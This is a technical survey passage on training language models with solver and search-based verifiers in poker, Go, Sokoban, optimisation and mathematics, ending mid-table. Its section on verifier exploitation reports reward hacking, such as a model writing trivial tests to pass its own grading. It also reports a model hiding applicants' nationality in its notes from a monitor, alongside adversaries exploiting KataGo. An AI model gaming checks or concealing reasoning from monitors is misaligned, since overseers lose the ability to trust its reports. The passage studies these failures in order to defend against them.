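An iteration of CFR can cover the whole game, so 100 iterations are not comparable with 100 simulations. CFR also takes a great deal of computation in large games. For Limit Texas Hold'em, a full 52-card game with fixed bet sizes, researchers often use DeepCFR, which estimates the regrets with neural networks.

### A reward based on regret

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, turned the regrets from a trained CFR solver into a reward for each move. The reward for action a is its regret, standardised over the available actions:

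$$R(a) = \frac{r(a) - \text{mean}_j\, r(a_j)}{\text{std}_j\, r(a_j)}$$

This reward doesn't preserve the solver's mix either. With only two actions, as in every Kuhn poker decision, standardising gives +1 to the action with the higher regret and −1 to the other, however close the two are. In the example with regrets of 2 and 4, CFR bets with the jack one third of the time, but the reward for that bet is always −1.

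Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. The model first imitated about 5,000 decisions by a CFR solver, with explanations written by GPT-5-mini. It then trained with the regret reward by playing against an opponent that moved at random. Dai and colleagues also tried the regret reward without the imitation stage, and imitation followed by games against copies of the model that rewarded only the game's result.

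The table shows chips won over 100 games, with the model playing half of them in each seat. The averages cover four language models and four conventional poker programs, including CFR+, a faster version of CFR. The untrained model did not play itself, so its average covers seven opponents.

| Training | Kuhn, against CFR+ | Kuhn, average | Leduc, against CFR+ | Leduc, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
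| None | −36.0 | −28.8 | −68.5 | −47.9 |
| Regret reward only | −5.0 | +4.1 | −55.0 | −23.6 |
| Imitation, then result reward | −14.0 | +10.7 | −103.5 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | −2.0 | +17.1 | −34.0 | −9.8 |

Imitation followed by the regret reward gave the best average in both games, but the small differences mean little. A player wins or loses one or two chips in each game of Kuhn poker, so the standard deviation of the total over 100 independent games would be between 10 and 20 chips. Leduc pots can be larger, so chance affects those results more.

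In Leduc, the paper's results table shows that the model trained with the regret reward alone did better than the untrained model against all seven opponents they had in common. The paper's text reports no improvement, but the result it quotes, a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini, belongs to the model trained with the result reward. The model trained with the regret reward alone won 2.5 chips against that opponent.

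The near-tie with CFR+ in Kuhn poker doesn't show that the model learned to mix. As the table of bluffing rates shows, an equilibrium opponent wins no more from a player who bluffs far too often than from one who bluffs correctly. It gains only from outright mistakes, such as calling with a jack. So unless the loss of 34 chips in Leduc is due to chance, it comes from such mistakes and not merely from wrong frequencies. Measuring exploitability, which is practical in both games, would show how well the model mixes.

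### Letting the model call the solver

Dai and colleagues judged the regret reward insufficient because the model still lost to CFR+ in Leduc and got basic facts wrong. They had GPT-4.1-mini grade the model's explanations from 0 to 2. In Leduc, training raised the score for game-theoretic reasoning from 0.95 to 1.93, but raised factual accuracy only from 0.86 to 1.06. In one example, the model recommended a move as optimal even though the prompt had listed it as illegal. The model had learned the style of expert analysis but could not calculate hand strength or the opponent's likely cards.

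Their next system, ToolPoker, queries a solver during play. The solver returns a recommended action along with figures such as the chance of winning, and the model then writes its analysis and chooses a move. In training, the model earns +1 for matching the solver's action and −1 for any other, plus smaller rewards for correct formatting and successful queries.

ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc and 5 to DeepCFR in Limit Texas Hold'em, compared with 34.0 and 70.2 for the model trained with imitation and the regret reward. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to occasional failed queries, but losses this small could also be due to chance. The improvement shows that the model can use a solver, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the solver's strategy. In a version trained only by imitation, intermittent access to the solver hurt factual accuracy first, while the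 style of reasoning held up.

Direct access to the solver can also preserve its mix of actions, despite the match reward. If the solver draws one action and gives it to both the model and the verifier, the model always earns +1 by copying it, and so reproduces the solver's random choices. If the verifier draws separately, copying matches only five times in nine in the jack example, while always checking matches six times in nine.

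Written advice during play can also help. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave language models rules compiled by experienced players, with no further training and no solver. They tested the models in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. They measured losses in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. GPT-5.5 lost 0.132 big blinds per hand with an ordinary prompt and 0.057 with the rules. A program that followed the rules without a language model also lost 0.132, so the model and the rules did better together than either did alone.

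### Agreement with a solver in SpinGPT

Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained SpinGPT to play Spin & Go, a fast three-player poker tournament, without consulting a solver during play. The model is based on Llama 3.1 8B and first learned from 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional player. A second stage used 270,000 hands from a CFR-based solver, along with 50,000 of the human examples, and made the solver's action more probable relative to the alternatives. This stage used a fixed set of hands, so the solver did not evaluate positions that the model reached in its own games.

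For each solver hand, the preferred action was the one with the highest expected value. In an exact equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between have the same expected value, so tiny errors in the solver's estimates can determine which one the model learns to prefer.

The final model matched the solver's exact action in 72 percent of test decisions. In 78 percent, it chose the same type of action, with any bet within half a big blind of the solver's. The model scored lower on solver hands than on human hands, which Maugin and Cazenave attribute to finely balanced mixed strategies and precise bet sizes. They also point out that full agreement is impossible with a player who randomizes between actions.

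A model can even score higher on agreement by playing the wrong strategy. Suppose a player raises 70 percent of the time in some position and calls otherwise. A model that mixes in the same proportions agrees with that player's sampled actions only 58 percent of the time, while a model that always raises agrees 70 percent of the time. SpinGPT's score of 78 percent therefore shows that it often picks a move the solver recommends, but not whether it plays each move at the right frequency.

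The match results come from different versions of the model. The version trained only on human decisions played two-player matches against Slumbot, the winner of a 2018 computer poker competition. It had learned to play with about 25 big blinds, but these matches used 200, and at first it lost heavily by betting everything too often. Maugin and Cazenave then added a rule that replaced those bets with smaller ones. With this rule, it won 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 12.9.

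The final version of SpinGPT never played Slumbot. It beat the version trained only on human decisions by 13.2 ± 7.24 big blinds per 100 hands, over 10,000 hands with starting stacks of 25 big blinds. This is good evidence that the solver data improved its play against that opponent. It doesn't establish that the model became harder to exploit, because a strategy can beat its predecessor and still have weaknesses that the predecessor doesn't exploit. In the three-player format SpinGPT was built for, even an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing on average.

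## How can a learner exploit a search-based verifier?

Verifier exploitation means earning reward through a verifier's errors or gaps instead of through better play. It can happen without planning, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn moves that the oracle overrates, or moves that achieve nothing but still earn points under the reward rule. If it trains against a fixed engine, it may learn a trick that beats only that engine. If the verifier checks only the chosen move, false reasoning written before that move doesn't lower the reward.

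The strongest evidence comes from Go, where researchers trained programs that beat a superhuman engine but lose to amateurs. Much less evidence exists about language models rewarded by search.

### Moves the oracle overrates

An approximate oracle will sometimes reward a losing move, and a model that learns to play that move gets full reward while its results get worse. This may explain the decline of the Tic-Tac-Toe model trained with 100 simulations, but so could random noise. Egashira and colleagues describe a clearer case, an arithmetic experiment in which a lenient verifier soon accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave.

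That verifier never changed. Its error rate rose because the models' answers changed, and the same can happen with an oracle. The disagreement rate depends on both the moves the model chooses and the positions it reaches:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat V(s,a) \neq V^*(s,a)\big]$$

Here d(s) is the fraction of training positions equal to s, and the last factor is 1 where the approximate verifier differs from the exact one and 0 elsewhere. Training changes π, which also changes d because different moves lead to different positions. Yuan and colleagues' bound on the gradient error holds d fixed, so it doesn't cover the change in d.

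Suppose a position has ten legal moves. Only move A is good, but the oracle also accepts move B, which loses. A model that chooses at random plays B 10 percent of the time, so the oracle misjudges 10 percent of the model's choices. Training rewards A and B equally. If the model ends up playing each half the time, the oracle misjudges 50 percent of the model's choices, even though B is still the only move it gets wrong. Chance during training could also lead the model to play only A or only B.

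Suppose that B leads to unusual positions, where the oracle misjudges 30 percent of the model's moves, compared with 5 percent after any other move. With state groups, more games reach those positions even before the model has learned anything, because the training program plays one of the top-scoring candidates. With four random candidates, the chance that at least one is A or B is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, and half of those games continue with B.

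| Model and way of choosing the move played | Games that continue with B (percent) | Oracle's error rate afterwards (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one response | 10 | 7.5 |
| Untrained, best of four | 30 | 12.4 |
| Untrained, best of eight | 42 | 15.4 |
| Trained, A and B equally likely | 50 | 17.5 |

Yuan and colleagues recognise that sampling more candidates strengthens this shift, and describe four candidates as a compromise between guided exploration and a changed mix of positions. With their exact Sokoban solver, the shift only takes the model to better positions. With an approximate oracle, the shift could raise or lower the oracle's error rate. An engine that learned mostly from strong play may judge the positions that follow good moves more accurately than the unusual ones a beginner creates, in which case its error rate would fall as the model improved.

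Training on a fixed set of positions stops d from changing. LoGos, the Go model from Ma and colleagues, learned this way from positions in human games. The model can still learn to favour moves that the oracle overrates in those positions, but those moves don't lead it to more positions that the oracle misjudges.

### Points without progress

A reward rule can have gaps even if the oracle behind it is exact. In the Minesweeper version of VPR, flagging a cell that must be a mine earns +1, the same as revealing a safe cell. But the player wins by revealing every safe cell, and flags are optional. A model could therefore flag every known mine before revealing anything else and lose no reward. The damage is limited because a 5-by-5 board has only five mines and the test allows 25 actions, which is enough to flag all five and reveal the other 20 cells one at a time.

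The current version of VPR rewards lucky guesses in Sudoku less than the rule described earlier does. A correct digit earns +1 only if it fills a cell whose digit the current grid forces or, when no cell is forced, one of the cells with the fewest remaining candidates. Other correct digits earn 0. A model can still guess when nothing is forced, and the verifier can't distinguish a guess from a deduction.

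Under CAST's solver signal alone, wasting a turn can score better on average than a risky push. In the earlier example with a cost-to-go of 7, a step forward scored 0.88 after compression and a dead end scored −2.64. If the model can't tell whether a push is safe, its average score for pushing is negative whenever the chance of progress is below 75 percent. An illegal move wastes the turn but scores 0. CAST's outcome reward counters this incentive, since a model that keeps wasting turns never wins.

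A progress reward can also lead a learner into a loop if its distances are wrong. VPR's Sokoban oracle is exact, so every rewarded move brings the solution one step closer, and a model that always earns +1 finishes the puzzle. But suppose a solver makes errors, and the player is three steps from the goal. The position behind has a cost-to-go of 4, and the one ahead has a true cost-to-go of 2, but the solver estimates it at 5. Stepping forward then scores −2, stepping back scores −1, and returning scores +1. A policy that takes the highest immediate score will walk back and forth between the starting position and the one behind it forever.

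These exploits are possibilities inferred from the rules. Yuan and colleagues don't report any model learning to loop or place flags instead of making progress, but their training runs lasted only 100 to 200 updates.

In a programming experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to exploit an incomplete check. The model, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in ordinary language. It first wrote test cases, which earned reward for being valid and correct, and then wrote code, which the training program graded with those tests. The reward did not measure how much of the problem the tests covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that made the coding step trivial, for example by giving every test the same expected output. It earned high reward, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality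 tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs. The experiment involved no game solver, but the cause was the same as with the Minesweeper flags, because the rule rewarded something easier than the task.

### Adversaries trained against KataGo

A model rewarded for beating a fixed engine can earn that reward by exploiting the engine's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the engine that later supplied the rewards for LoGos. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

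The adversary won almost every game. It lured KataGo into building a large, roughly circular group of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it had not become a strong Go player.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the engine's training games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

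The table shows how often adversaries won. KataGo measures its search in visits, which correspond roughly to simulations. The adversaries differ between programs, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72 |
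| KataGo retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo retrained, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| KataGo retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. Raising the 2022 network's search budget about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points. The results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so those win rates could be off by 10 points or more. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

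Retraining worked well against the attack KataGo had already seen. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary's win rate rose back to 47 percent at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack. Tseng and colleagues found that known attacks were easy to defend against, but that a newly trained adversary always found another one.

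Some of the new attacks worked much less often when KataGo searched more. One adversary, playing against the network that had gone through nine rounds of training, won 81 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Retraining and search together therefore stopped this attack almost completely, though another adversary still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

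### What this means for a strong oracle

An oracle can play better than any human on average and still badly misjudge certain positions. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before it lost the group.

If rewards were based on KataGo's win rates, almost every move in such a position would probably get a reward close to 0.99. The move that saves the group would get no more than an irrelevant one, so the model would learn nothing about the danger.

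A model rewarded by KataGo is more likely to learn this blind spot than to exploit it. LoGos was rewarded for agreeing with KataGo, not for defeating it as the adversary was. It also trained on fixed positions, so it could not steer a game towards positions that KataGo misjudges.

The attack also took far more effort than most oracle training of language models. The main adversary used about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's own training, had its own tree search, and could query KataGo's network on any position. A language model might therefore not find the same weakness during ordinary training. Still, the Go experiments show that strong play is not enough to certify an oracle, particularly if the learner can choose which positions the oracle judges.

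### Fixed opponents and self-play

The Go adversaries also show the limits of an outcome reward. They were rewarded only for winning, and the game program applied the rules correctly, yet they learned strategies that fail against amateurs. An early version, trained with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Once Wang, Gleave and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

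Self-play removes the fixed target. A trick that works against the current network also works against the learner, so training rewards the learner for fixing the flaw it exploits. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo learned through self-play and still had the weakness, as did several other strong Go programs trained in a similar way.

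Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may leave such gaps because both players always have the same strength and judge positions the same way. Neither learns to defend a circular group if the other doesn't know how to attack one. Their vision transformer had the same weakness, so the type of network is an unlikely cause and self-play remains a plausible one.

Training against a mixture of opponents might work better. In the nine-round defence, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. Each new version of KataGo usually beat all earlier adversaries when it used at least 16 visits. The final version still lost to new adversaries, perhaps because nine rounds produced too little variety. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so faster ways to find attacks would allow a much more varied defence.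 Tseng and colleagues also propose methods that train a population of players against one another.

The harm a fixed opponent does to a language model's training depends on where the reward comes from. If the reward is for winning, the model can earn it by exploiting the opponent's mistakes. If an oracle scores each move, the opponent affects only which positions come up. Dai and colleagues used a regret reward to train a poker model against a random opponent, so the model couldn't earn extra reward just by taking that opponent's chips. It may still have had too little practice in the situations that a good opponent creates.

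### Reasoning the verifier doesn't read

VPR's verifier scores only the move. This avoids the errors of a reward model that judges explanations, and it lets the language model reach a good move by any reasoning. But the reasoning receives the same advantage as the move, so if a false explanation precedes a good move, training makes both more probable.

This could help explain why top amateurs found LoGos's moves far more reliable than its explanations, which its reward never checked. The written analyses it was trained on before reinforcement learning may also have contributed to this gap.

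Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, built a more detailed Go reward but had the same gap. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a move, a likely continuation and an estimate of who was winning, then compared its answers with KataGo's analysis at 2,000 visits. The score had five parts:

| Part of the answer | Weight (percent) |
|---|---|
| Rank of the chosen move | 35 |
| Match with KataGo's main line of play | 30 |
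| Win-rate estimate | 15 |
| Estimate of the score difference | 15 |
| Format, including a limit of 150 words | 5 |

An illegal move scored 0 overall. No part of the score depended on whether the model's commentary was true.

Ananthula and Kumarappan collected 1,373 answers from o4-mini to 70 positions, about 20 per position. The best answer to each position scored 0.308 on average. Positions with more than 100 stones mostly scored near 0.05, which an answer can earn for its format alone. They leave full training with this reward to future work, so the scores show how o4-mini performed before any such training and can't show whether it would learn to exploit the reward.

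The paper also prints three of o4-mini's commentaries, which use Go vocabulary fluently but describe the boards wrongly. One board had only four stones, and the model still got their colours and locations wrong. Some of this may come from misreading coordinates, since two of the three stones it named would be correct if the board were turned upside down and the colours swapped. Three examples are too few to estimate how often the commentary is false.

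A separate Go experiment in the paper tested whether a small network's internal state contained KataGo's verdict while the network processed a commentary. A simple classifier reading that state picked the correct one of ten win-rate ranges 81.1 percent of the time when the network was trained with an additional objective, compared with 25.1 percent without it. The result is less impressive because templates generated the commentary partly from KataGo's own win probability, according to an appendix. The test also didn't measure whether text written by the network was true.

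The paper's main evidence about false explanations comes from programming. A model labelled properties of short programs, such as their running time, and explained the programs in words. In a version with 12 kinds of label, about 98 percent of the labels were correct, but the explanations often described a different program. In one example, the model labelled a sorting program correctly and then explained it as adding up a list. In a related run, only about 18 percent of the explanations stated the correct running time.

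Ananthula and Kumarappan gave their additional objective up to 10,000 times as much weight, but the explanations didn't improve. The objective acted on the model's internal state and had no direct effect on the words it produced. They acknowledge that they deliberately paired programs with the wrong explanations in the training data, so the false text is partly a result of the design. The experiment shows that correct labels don't guarantee a correct explanation, but it involved no reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence that rewarding moves makes explanations worse.

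Scoring the reasoning as well gives the model something new to exploit. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. Nationality affected whether the loans performed well, and with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide it in the notes in a form the monitor missed. For a Go commentary, it would be safer to check specific statements that a program can verify, such as the location of a stone or the number of liberties a group has. Even then, the model could learn to make only the kinds of statement the program checks.

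### Auditing with a larger search

If the oracle uses a small search budget during training, researchers can recheck a sample of its verdicts with a much larger one. The sample should come from the model's recent games, since the oracle's error rate can change as the model learns. It should also include many moves that earned the full reward, because exploitation would appear there. If the training reward keeps rising while the larger search finds more and more mistakes among the rewarded moves, the model may be exploiting the oracle.

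Rechecking 1 percent of moves with 100 times the search budget would double the oracle's total computation. If the larger search were reliable and found no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen rewarded moves, the researchers could be about 95 percent confident that the mistake rate was below 1 percent. They should also measure how much worse each rewarded move is than the best one, because harmless disagreements between equally good moves could otherwise hide a few serious errors.

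This kind of audit would work well for the Tic-Tac-Toe oracle, where 10,000 simulations find replies that 100 often miss. It would work less well for KataGo's blind spot. KataGo evaluated critical positions more accurately with more search but still lost most of its games at 10 million visits. Auditing with a larger version of the same search can miss any mistake that both searches make.

### Checking with a different engine

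Testing the trained model against an engine not used in its training is a good way to detect a narrow trick. The adversary that beat KataGo almost every time won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Either result would have shown that the adversary was not a strong player in general. Games against a human amateur would have shown this too, so the independent opponent does not have to be stronger than the oracle.

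A second engine is less reliable for deciding whether the oracle's verdict is right. Human players have successfully used the circular-group attack against both of those programs and others. Their developers trained them in similar ways, so their agreement on a position is weaker evidence than it seems. A program that works differently, such as an exact solver for small endgames, would be a more independent check.

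The LoGos benchmark lacked this independence, so a move that KataGo overrated would have earned reward in training and counted as correct in the test.

### Keeping the outcome reward

A model that learns moves the solver overrates will lose games, and an outcome reward penalizes those losses. CAST combines a small solver signal with a reward for winning, so it should correct some of the solver's mistakes. Outcome rewards work best when a program can check success exactly and there is no opponent to exploit, as in Sokoban.

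The outcome reward's correction is weakest for a beginner, because many groups contain no wins and only the oracle's signal remains. It also helps little if the learner can manipulate it. In the test-writing experiment, rewarding the model for passing the tests gave it an incentive to make them easy.

### Immediate credit from a far-sighted judge

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to remove that reason. They distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, where at least two actions have to work together. Writing easy tests is part of a two-step hack because it earns a reward only when the model later writes code to pass them.

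Instead of crediting an action with later rewards, MONA gives it only its own reward and a judge's estimate of how useful it will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the judge's approval. When the model writes its tests, it gets no credit for passing them later, so training doesn't reward easy tests unless the judge approves of them. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its code did much better on the separate tests.

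The judge must not base its approval on what happened after the action. If it did, a successful scheme would raise the approval for its own first step, and the incentive to scheme would return. This condition rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps. The play-out reward that Yuan and colleagues used as a baseline appears to violate the condition, because the model's own continuations determine the score of each move.

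VPR gives immediate credit, so its structure is close to MONA's, with the oracle's search supplying the foresight. A solver that explores continuations without using the learner's later play appears to meet MONA's condition on approval. The model then gains nothing by making a poor move to reach a position that the oracle will misjudge. It can still drift into such positions if the oracle overrates the moves that lead there.

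CAST lacks this protection because its outcome term credits early moves with the final result. This hardly matters in Sokoban, where the outcome reward is a useful safeguard because the program checks the final board exactly and a plan that wins is a good plan. But in a task where the model can influence how the program measures success, the outcome reward would encourage the model to exploit that measurement.

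MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people wouldn't approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players at first and later proved brilliant. Training on a human judge's approval would not have taught a model to play it. Partly for this reason, they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited. They intend it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

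MONA also does not help when the oracle scores a single action wrongly. In the Tic-Tac-Toe position where a weak search scores a losing corner above the drawing move, the model is rewarded immediately for playing the corner, without needing a multi-step plan. The drawing move would earn more only if the oracle were more accurate or another reward reflected the loss.

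## What can serve as the oracle when no solver exists?

Most of the work people give to language models has no solver. For example, no program can determine which step should come next halfway through a mathematical argument or a customer-service call. As oracles for such work, researchers have tried solvers that are fast only on small versions of a task, trial runs in the task's environment, searches over the model's own reasoning, and advice from a stronger language model.

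### Solvers for small problems

Many planning problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Adding up the length of a delivery route is quick, but the number of possible routes grows very rapidly as stops are added. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) built a family of such tasks, called OPT★, in *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*. Each task has a program that checks whether a step is allowed, another that scores finished solutions, and a setting that controls the size of the problem.

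If a solver is fast enough, it can act as a value oracle for partial solutions. The model proposes eight next steps, and the solver looks for the best solution still reachable after each one, within a fixed search budget. The rewards depend only on how the steps rank. With G steps, the one ranked k earns

$$r_k = r_{\max} - (k-1)\,\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{G-1}$$

Suppose three proposed steps lead to solutions worth 100, 99 and 60, and a fourth breaks a rule. If rewards are spaced evenly by rank from 1 to 0, the four steps earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The one-point drop from 100 to 99 then lowers the reward as much as the 39-point drop from 99 to 60.

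In their main test, Astorga and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to assign people to roles. The table shows how often the model chose a step that led to the best solution, averaged over four difficulty levels. The model was not trained on MaxSAT, which involves satisfying as many logical conditions as possible, or on machine scheduling.

| Training | Role assignment | MaxSAT | Scheduling |
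|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 57.2 | 30.0 |
| Mathematics | 24.8 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| Programming | 24.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| Role assignment, with solver | 37.7 | 72.5 | 34.1 |

Solver-guided training helped on all three tasks, while training on mathematics or programming barely helped. But the table doesn't include a model trained on role assignment with an outcome reward, so the gain could come from practising this type of problem as much as from the solver's feedback on each step. The training and test positions also all lie on the solver's path to a good solution, so the scores don't measure how well the model recovers from its mistakes.

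A solver that works only on small problems is useful if the model can apply what it learns to larger ones. Astorga and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on a puzzle that requires rotating and placing pieces to cover a set of cells. The figures are the percentage of test positions where at least one of eight answers was right.

| Training examples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
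|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 4,000 from level 1 | 32.4 | 38.4 | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 from each level | 10.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 5.2 |
| 4,000 from level 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Training on the smallest puzzles helped a good deal at level 3 but very little at level 4. Training only on the largest puzzles didn't help at all, even though a solver ranked the steps. The solver can rank only the steps the model proposes, so it has little to reward when the model almost never proposes a good one.

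### Search when the solver is too slow

For problems where no solver is fast enough, Astorga and colleagues let the model search for its own training examples. A tree search starts from the beginning of each problem, and the model proposes the steps. The program removes illegal steps and merges proposals that word the same step differently. The model then trains to copy every step of the highest-scoring complete solution. This method needs only the two checking programs, but the model also copies any poor steps in the best solution found.

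Across four tasks, 72.8 percent of the finished solutions obeyed all the constraints when the search removed illegal steps and merged duplicates. That fell to 16.4 percent without removing illegal steps and 19.8 percent without merging duplicates. With both in place, 16 attempts found a solution within 5 percent of the optimum 88.9 percent of the time.

These experiments used tasks that do have a solver, so the researchers could compare the two methods. On knapsack problems, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a limit, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own best solutions came close to one trained with the solver's help. The gap was smallest on the easier levels.

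A theorem in the same paper helps explain why this gets harder as problems grow. If the best solution could be any of N roughly equally likely candidates, and the search has gathered I bits of information about which one it is, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

With about a million candidates (N = 2²⁰) and 4 bits of information, the search finds the best solution at most 25 percent of the time. With 2⁴⁰ candidates and the same information, the limit falls to 12.5 percent. A larger problem therefore needs a longer search or a model that makes better proposals. Without a solver, we also can't directly tell how far the best solution found is from the optimum.

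### Trial runs in the real environment

A program that can copy a game in progress can try out moves without a solver. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and 2048. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears in a random place after every move.

ProAct's first stage turns search into written examples. A tree search plays out several continuations in the real game, including some that end badly. A language model reads them and chooses a move, or backtracks if the position looks poor. Another step condenses this record into a short explanation of why the chosen move is better than the others. The student model then learns from 25,000 explanations for the game 2048 and 8,000 for Sokoban. Because the continuations come from the game itself, the explanations are less likely to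 describe impossible boards.

The second stage uses rollouts, games played on from a position to estimate its value. The language model takes three to six seconds to make one move, which is far too slow for this. Yu and colleagues therefore let a random player finish the games, and it can play more than 1,000 games of 2048 in under three seconds. With M rollouts of at most T moves each, the value of a move is

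$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k r_{i,k}$$

where r is the immediate reward for the move and r_{i,k} are the rewards collected in rollout i. In one version, GRPO compares these values across several answers to the same position. If all the answers choose the same move, the program compares that move with the average over all possible moves, so the model still learns something.

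The table shows the score in 2048 and the average number of boxes placed on targets in Sokoban.

| Model | 2048 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 721 | 0.39 |
| After learning from explanations | 3,335 | 0.72 |
| After reinforcement learning with random rollouts | 4,504 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 4,040 | 1.89 |

The written explanations account for about 70 percent of the improvement in the game 2048. The rollouts don't account for all of the rest, because reinforcement learning without them also helps. The Sokoban figure of 0.94 is inflated, because the reinforcement-learning stage trained on the same levels used to measure it.

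Tests on new levels and altered rules gave mixed results. Adding random rollouts to Proximal Policy Optimization raised the average on new Sokoban levels from 0.90 boxes to 1.18. But it lowered the 2048 score from 487 to 465 on a smaller board, and from 6,249 to 5,818 in a version whose smallest tile is 3.

Random play is a more useful guide in 2048 than in Sokoban. In 2048, every merge scores points, so even a random player's results contain some information about the position. In Sokoban, by contrast, a random player rarely solves the puzzle. In 2048, 10 rollouts per move gave worse results than none, while 100 and 1,000 gave better ones. In Sokoban, 10 rollouts worked better than 100 or 1,000.

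Yu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many failed Sokoban games hides the few successes. This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over more games doesn't shrink the expected gap between two moves, and GRPO's normalisation would magnify a small gap anyway. Perhaps random play was a poor guide to the better move, and more rollouts only measured its results more precisely. That would be the same problem as in the Tic-Tac-Toe position where more random games made the losing corner look better.

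Rollouts also require an environment that the program can copy or reset. A game or a simulated shop allows this, but a live website or a real customer doesn't. In a shop like WebShop, random clicks would almost never lead to the right purchase, so a language model would have to propose the actions, which makes each search use a lot of compute. To save compute, one could search a limited number of shopping tasks, then train a second model to predict the values the search found. That model could score new steps with little compute, but it would repeat the search's errors and add its own, and the shopping model could learn to exploit those errors.

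### Search over the model's own reasoning

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer but not a half-finished solution. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) turns the answer check into scores for individual steps. The model proposes several ways to continue a solution, and a tree search extends them toward final answers. A solution with a correct final answer scores +1, and one that is wrong or unfinished scores −1.

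The search passes each result back along the path that led to it. Step i of a solution with l steps receives the result multiplied by

$$\max\left(\frac{i}{l},\ 0.1\right)$$

In a correct 20-step solution, the first step receives 0.1, the tenth 0.5 and the last 1. These amounts add up over repeated searches, and a step that has led to a correct answer keeps its positive score even if later attempts from it fail. If the search finds no correct answer, the program uses the wrong solution that the model was most confident about as a negative example.

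These scores are much less accurate than a solver's. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the mistaken step gets a positive score. When the search finds only wrong answers, the correct steps in the chosen solution are penalised too.

Wu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They focused the search on problems the model got wrong in all four attempts. The table compares DeepSearch with continuing the earlier kind of training, using average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

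| Further training | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| Outcome reward, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78 |
| Outcome reward, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08 |
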